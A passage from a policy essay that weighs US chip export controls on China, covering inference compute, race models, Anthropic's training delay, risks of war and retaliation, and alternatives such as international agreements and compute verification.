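Export controls could slow a rival even if they never reduced the size of its training runs. Heim and Huang note that AI companies typically spend 60 to 80 percent of their compute on running models for users, and that restricting a whole country's AI services is easier than restricting any one training run. A shortage would limit uses that need many copies of a model, such as watching an entire population, much more than uses that need only a few, such as designing a weapon.

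The new rule may restrict running models less than training them. Chinese laboratories may respond by training at home and running their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This would make sense because the rule exempts data centres below a size threshold. A large training run needs far more chips working together than one exempt site can hold, but a company can serve its customers from many small sites, as long as regulators don't count them as linked.

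Chinese chips also compare better at inference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of chips with domestic memory will rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028 when measured by memory bandwidth, but stay around 1 percent when measured by arithmetic speed. At an assumed price of $20,000, Huawei's Ascend 950DT offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but Huawei still can't make enough of them.

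Inference would matter most once AI systems did the research, because the number of chips would then limit the number of researchers. Suppose China builds AGI a month before the United States but has a ninth of the compute, so it can run only a ninth as many copies. If the speed of research rises with the square root of the number of copies, the Americans work three times as fast as the Chinese once they have AGI, and they catch up in about two weeks. If speed rises in direct proportion to the number of copies, they catch up in about four days. Even if controls failed to stop China from reaching AGI first, they could still keep it from gaining much by being first.

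A government could reduce this disadvantage by moving chips from serving ordinary users to research. A company that uses 60 to 80 percent of its compute to serve customers could raise its research compute to between two and a half and five times its current level by ending that service. China might do this sooner than the United States if it thought AGI was close, and it would then have several months of nearly equal research effort before American companies were willing, or forced, to do the same.

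## Whether a delay justifies the costs and dangers of imposing it

The sixth premise is that delaying China is worth the costs and that no better means exists. So far the controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by at most about four months, and stricter enforcement might add a few more. A delay that short is worth little by itself. Its value depends mostly on whether American developers use the time to make their systems safer and whether the controls make China more dangerous in the meantime.

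### Three tests

Withholding chips harms people who have done nothing wrong, so it needs a justification. Courts and ethicists often judge such measures by three tests. A measure is effective if it makes achieving its aim more likely. It is necessary if no less harmful measure would achieve as much. It is proportionate if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, including harm to bystanders.

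Whether a delay is justified depends on its aim. A delay of a few months could be effective in a close race to be first, but it does almost nothing to keep AGI from China permanently.

A rough calculation can compare the benefit of the controls with the risk of war. In an earlier example with invented numbers, a two-month delay cut China's chance of being first from 25 to 16 percent. Suppose also that whoever is first has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its AGI, in which case it doesn't matter who built it. The controls then have about an 8 percent chance (0.09 × 0.9) of replacing a Chinese-controlled AGI with an American-controlled one. If a war over Taiwan would do as much harm as that replacement prevents, the controls' benefit is canceled if they raise the chance of war by about 8 percentage points. If the war would do twice as much harm, a rise of about 4 points is enough.

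Nobody can estimate the chance of a war to within 4 percentage points, so the case for the controls is much more secure if the delay has some further benefit. Advocates usually cite time for safety work.

### A larger lead as time for safety work

Amodei illustrated this argument with numbers in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He said the United States might spend six months of a two-year lead making its own systems safe and still be ahead. But if the two countries were level, he said, each would have to worry that the other's AI was unsafe and that the other country would dominate it, so neither could risk slowing down.

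Amodei hoped export controls could create the necessary lead without the United States having to hurry, but he said the plan "may be futile". Aschenbrenner had made a similar proposal in 2024. According to Rendall and colleagues, he wanted the United States to "cash in" part of its lead for extra safety work, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He also holds that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. On that view, a slowdown of one or two years requires an equally long lead, but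 the best Chinese models are only two to eight months behind.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, says that even two years would be too short. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If he is right, chip controls could not plausibly create a long enough lead, and the United States would need an agreement with China. On Amodei's view, the controls could supply part of the time needed, though probably only a few months.

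### Closeness and caution in models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically the idea that a bigger lead permits more caution. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

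A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would work with probability *s* − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it holds back, the leader wins, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. The two options are equally good when *s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), and therefore when:

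**leader's safety = Δ / e** (or 1, if Δ is larger than *e*)

In the simplest form of the safety-buffer argument, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it takes more, the follower will gamble and overtake it. With maximum enmity, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Doubling the lead to 0.4 cuts that chance to 60 percent.

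The same formula implies that export controls can make the leader less safe, because the leader's safety depends partly on the follower's enmity, or fear of losing, which controls may increase. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, which allows a safety level of 0.4. If controls raise the lead to 0.3 but also raise enmity to 0.75, the allowed safety level stays at 0.4. If they raise enmity to 1, it falls to 0.3. Controls make the leader safer only if they increase the lead by a larger factor than they increase enmity.

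What the teams know also matters. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams with μ set to 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Disaster is least likely when teams don't know where they stand relative to one another. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut corners than a team that doesn't know its position. The risk also rises with the number of competitors. With five teams, maximum enmity and full knowledge of one another's positions, the chance of disaster is 83 percent.

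This is awkward for arms control because inspectors who check an agreement also learn how capable each side is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can stop teams from building the trust to reach an agreement. Their model also leaves out knowledge of whether a rival is keeping its safety promises, which an agreement would provide.

The follower in the model can respond only by cutting its own safety, but a real follower could also smuggle chips, steal the leader's AI models, build its own factories or attack. The model also assumes that the race is a single contest with one winner, and that each extra unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount.

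A more serious problem with applying it to export controls is that Δ measures the gap between the top two teams, which in late 2026 are both American companies. A wider gap between them and China gives neither company room to slow down unless the other slows down too. In answer to ChinaTalk, Amodei said that one law can bind every company in a country. But *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reported in September that President Trump wasn't interested in slowing development and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Some people also thought the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating on their own.

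A newer model, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), treats the decision as one for governments. Two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, which carries an assumed 15 percent chance of catastrophe. When they are nearly level, both race unless they strongly fear losing control. When the gap is larger, the leader may prefer to pause while the follower still prefers to race, because it sees a chance to overtake. A larger lead can therefore make the leader more careful but not the follower, whose AI could still cause the catastrophe.

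Roussel and colleagues also found that a mutual pause becomes easier when winning is worth less. Chip controls don't reduce what the winner gains. Sharing the benefits of AI with China, as Amodei proposed in 2025, might do so if Beijing believed the promise.

### Whether developers spend their lead on safety

Both models assume that a leader will slow down when its lead allows it to. The best evidence on whether this happens is Anthropic's delay in training its next model, which Amodei revealed on 30 November 2026 (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh 2026). Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve the next one.

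The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Three days is between 1 and 5 percent of the American lead of two to eight months. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, so it loses much less than six weeks of progress.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait after each new model would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick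 fog near the Grand Canyon.

The figure of 126 days gives the safety-buffer argument some support. It is longer than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait, and about the same as the four months by which the controls may be delaying China at the end of 2026. The United States could in principle impose a 60-day wait on all its developers and be no further behind or less far ahead of China than it would have been without the controls. But Congress has not passed such a law, so developers mostly use the time that the controls provide to build more capable models.

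One company's decision doesn't prove that companies never use a lead to improve safety. Anthropic described the 14-day wait as an experiment, and a company that slows down alone loses ground to its American competitors as well as to China, so voluntary delays will probably be short. The safety-buffer argument therefore supports chip controls combined with limits on American developers much more than it supports chip controls alone.

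### How China might respond

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state pursuing a decisive lead in AI runs a serious risk of war. If superintelligence would let one country disarm another, the country that is behind has reason to attack before its rival builds it. It could limit the attack, for example to a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping that its rival would not respond with nuclear weapons. In a war game they cite, the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leading state.

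Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand how important superintelligence is, the leader might hide its progress, or the rival might think it had a good enough chance of winning. Chinese officials have heard so much about AGI that they are unlikely to miss the importance of superintelligence, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city are hard to hide. That leaves China's belief that it can win, or at least keep up. Successful chip controls would destroy that belief, so on Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, the controls become more dangerous as they become more effective.

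In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a milder version of the same behaviour. They think the major powers may soon deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, mainly through cyberattacks, much as nuclear powers deter one another from attacking. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and say they are describing it, not recommending attacks. If they are right, a large American lead would not last, because China would sabotage the leading project before it succeeded, and the delay from chip controls would be worth less than it seems.

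One specific danger is a war over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Bauschard cites a 2025 report from FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AGI. He writes that a big American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. Controls could also reduce what China would lose in such a war, because the destruction of Taiwan's chip factories would hurt China less if it already couldn't buy their best chips.

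There are good reasons to doubt that China would go to war over this. Rendall and colleagues point out that superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. China's policy on Taiwan also has causes much older than AI. But Rendall and colleagues think the risk of war would rise sharply if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

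All of these claims rest on argument, because no state has gone to war to stop another from building AGI, and a war game shows only what its players thought they would do.

China, by contrast, has already retaliated through trade. In December 2024, one day after a new round of American chip controls, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. The rules copied a feature of the American ones by covering goods made abroad that contained even small amounts of the Chinese materials.

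The rare-earth controls came during a wider trade dispute, shortly after Washington extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, so restrictions on AI chips were only part of the cause. After Trump met Xi in South Korea, both governments suspended their new measures for a year. China had shown that its retaliation could impose large costs without force and get the United States to suspend a restriction.

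It's less clear that the controls have made China race harder towards AGI. Chan told a House committee that China has pushed for self-sufficiency in chips, and its laboratories have worked on efficiency, but both would make sense for a country that only wanted a strong AI industry. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may start to race because Americans keep saying it already is. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown combined with tighter chip controls. China's commerce ministry took it as "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony, Stan reported. The ministry's response is a sign of distrust, but an official statement is weak evidence of what China's laboratories are doing.

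### Applying the same principle to other countries

A principle that justifies chip controls should still be acceptable when other states apply it. Under one version, a state may restrict another's supplies if the other would gravely threaten it by reaching AGI first. China can make that claim as easily as the United States. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who took this seriously would have a strong reason to withhold rare earths, or the electrical equipment that American data centres import. Someone who accepts this version can still support chip controls, but can't call Chinese retaliation illegitimate.

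A second version is based on harm to the world and allows restrictions only on the state whose AGI would be more dangerous. This doesn't automatically entitle China to do the same, but it requires comparing the two governments and judging which country's developers are more likely to lose control of their systems.

The second version also applies to some allies. A company in a friendly democracy could come close to AGI while skipping its safety tests, and an AGI that escaped from it would be as dangerous as one that escaped in Beijing. Anyone who supports chip controls out of fear of losing control of AGI should therefore want to restrict that ally too, while anyone worried only about authoritarian rule should not. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited chip sales to some friendly countries, but mainly because the government feared that chips and model weights would leak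 to its rivals.

Slowing Chinese developers down could raise the overall risk if they tested their models more thoroughly than American developers and were less likely to lose control of them, as the earlier comparison of an American and a Chinese AGI showed. A restriction justified by safety should therefore specify which safety practices would end it, but the American chip rules don't.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes controls that would pass this test. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. China could qualify by regulating its developers properly, and an ally that failed to do so would lose its supply of chips. Persuading the United States to accept the same inspections would be difficult, but a country that refuses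 them can hardly claim that its policy is about safety.

### Economic and diplomatic costs

The controls cost Nvidia less than the full value of its sales to China, which were about $17 billion, or 13 percent of its revenue, in the year to January 2025. As long as other customers will buy every chip Nvidia can make, it can usually sell a chip to someone else when it refuses a Chinese order. The clearest loss came from the H20, which Nvidia had made for China and could not easily sell elsewhere. In April 2025 the company warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, and it later took a charge of $4.5 billion. Losing sales to China would hurt Nvidia more if demand elsewhere fell.

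Leverage is harder to value. A country that buys American chips and writes its software for them has something to lose if the United States cuts it off. Once the United States imposes a ban, it can no longer threaten one, although it can still offer to lift it. But chips that China already owns provide little leverage, since nobody can take them back. Amodei told ChinaTalk that rented chips worried him less than exported ones because the supplier can cut off access at once. Even so, he thought the government would eventually have to stop Chinese companies from renting them on a large scale.

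The largest harm from the controls may be to ordinary users in China. Under one assumption used earlier, Chinese developers would have had about 11 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 without the controls, instead of 4.5 million. Most of the missing chips would have gone to services for businesses, students, hospitals and others with no part in any race. These users run short before the army or a national AGI project does. Nobody seems to have measured this harm, but it counts against the proportionality of the controls even if they also make the Chinese state's surveillance more expensive.

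The controls also burden allies. The American rules bind foreign companies, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the first round in 2022 as "sweeping, unilateral, extraterritorial". The Netherlands and Japan adopted similar controls in 2023 under American pressure, although their toolmakers sold a great deal to China. The European Commission objected when the AI Diffusion Rule put some members of the European Union in a less favoured tier than others. The remote-access rule of November 2026 now burdens Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, although the policy is aimed at China. These governments have continued to cooperate so far, but the controls depend on foreign cooperation, especially from the Netherlands and Taiwan.

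Companies on both sides of the debate have money at stake. Nvidia argues that every chip it can't sell in China brings Huawei another customer. The argument may be partly right, but Nvidia would make it even if it were wrong. Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, as the Tsinghua University researcher Xiao Qian pointed out in the Chinese state press, and chips that don't go to China remain available to American developers. The leading company also has the most to gain from rules that keep every company in its current position, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

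Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the training delay, according to Parekh, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost the company much. The delay therefore does less to make Amodei's concern credible than a costly one would. Huawei also gains, since American controls remove its strongest competitor at home. This helps explain why the Chinese government complains about the controls while restricting Nvidia's chips itself.

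### Less harmful ways to get the same benefit

The controls fail the necessity test if a less harmful policy would delay China as much. The simplest alternative is to sell China a limited number of chips. Suppose China had received another 500,000 H200s in 2026. The compute gap at year's end would have been about 8-fold instead of 9-fold. By the earlier formula, China's lag would have shrunk by about two weeks if effective compute grows 24-fold a year, or three and a half weeks if only methods improve. At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, the sale would have brought in $15 billion, of which the US government would have taken a quarter. Selling chips is more dangerous if one laboratory gets them all, or if the limit rises every year. Still, a moderate sale reduces the delay so little that a complete ban is hard to defend as necessary.

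Governments could instead forbid only harmful uses, such as military ones, and let civilians buy freely. This would spare ordinary users, but it is very hard to enforce because hospitals and armies can use the same chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that export controls depend on someone being able to check how a chip is used after its sale, but provide no means of doing so. Software can distinguish AI training from other work in a data centre with 95 percent accuracy, but only when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against someone trying to hide the work, and it can't identify what the training is for.

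An agreement with China to limit the most dangerous AI development would address the risk of losing control as well as the fear of a Chinese lead. Katzke and Futerman think that both sides would want one. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to winning a race but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that puts the chance of the other holding back at *q* does better to hold back itself when:

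**10q > 2q + (1 − q)**

This is true whenever *q* is above one in nine, so little trust is needed. The threshold depends on how much a state values racing alone. If racing alone is worth 8 instead of 2, *q* must be above one in three. If it is worth more than 10, the state will race whatever it expects its rival to do, which is why people who believe in a decisive advantage are pessimistic about agreements.

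Checking compliance would be difficult. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would help inspectors. That expectation was reasonable in 2024 but is less so now, because a frontier training run may occupy only a few percent of a company's chips, and the same chips serve customers the rest of the time. Inspectors can already find large data centres by their electricity use, but they would need better tools to determine what the chips inside were doing.

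One such tool is a meter on the chip that counts its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop one, and that it would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work began now, the meter would be in wide enough use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, too late for most of the period when a delay could matter. Inspections and records from cloud companies could start sooner. Leicht and Singer report that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have called for better tools to slow and verify development, but describe the science as "nascent".

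Chip controls could be part of such an agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide limit on the size of training runs, enforced through export controls, chip registries and production quotas. The limit would fall as methods improved, and at the present rate of progress it might have to fall every few months. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power over more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This plan is almost the opposite of using chip controls to preserve an American lead.

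People also disagree about the order in which governments should try these measures. Lifland thinks the United States should first pause its own AI research to show China that it is serious, then negotiate, and try to slow China down only if the talks fail and Beijing seems determined to race. Amodei rejects a pause and would talk to China while "holding the line on export controls".

The record so far gives each of them some support. Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 as "fearmongering", which suggests that talks alone would not have achieved much. But that same month, during a state visit to Washington, the two governments took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The chip controls were still in force, so they don't rule out cooperation on safety. The hotline is a small step, since it would let each side warn the other of an accident but wouldn't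 limit what either can build. Leicht and Singer think China may become more willing to slow down as its own developers see dangerous behaviour in their models.

If the United States wants more from China than a hotline, it has to decide what it would give up in return. China has no reason to accept inspections or limits on training if the controls will stay in place whatever it does, but an offer to sell it more chips as it met agreed safety standards would give it one. In November 2026, the United States instead tightened the rules on remote access without naming any safety measure that would lead it to relax them.
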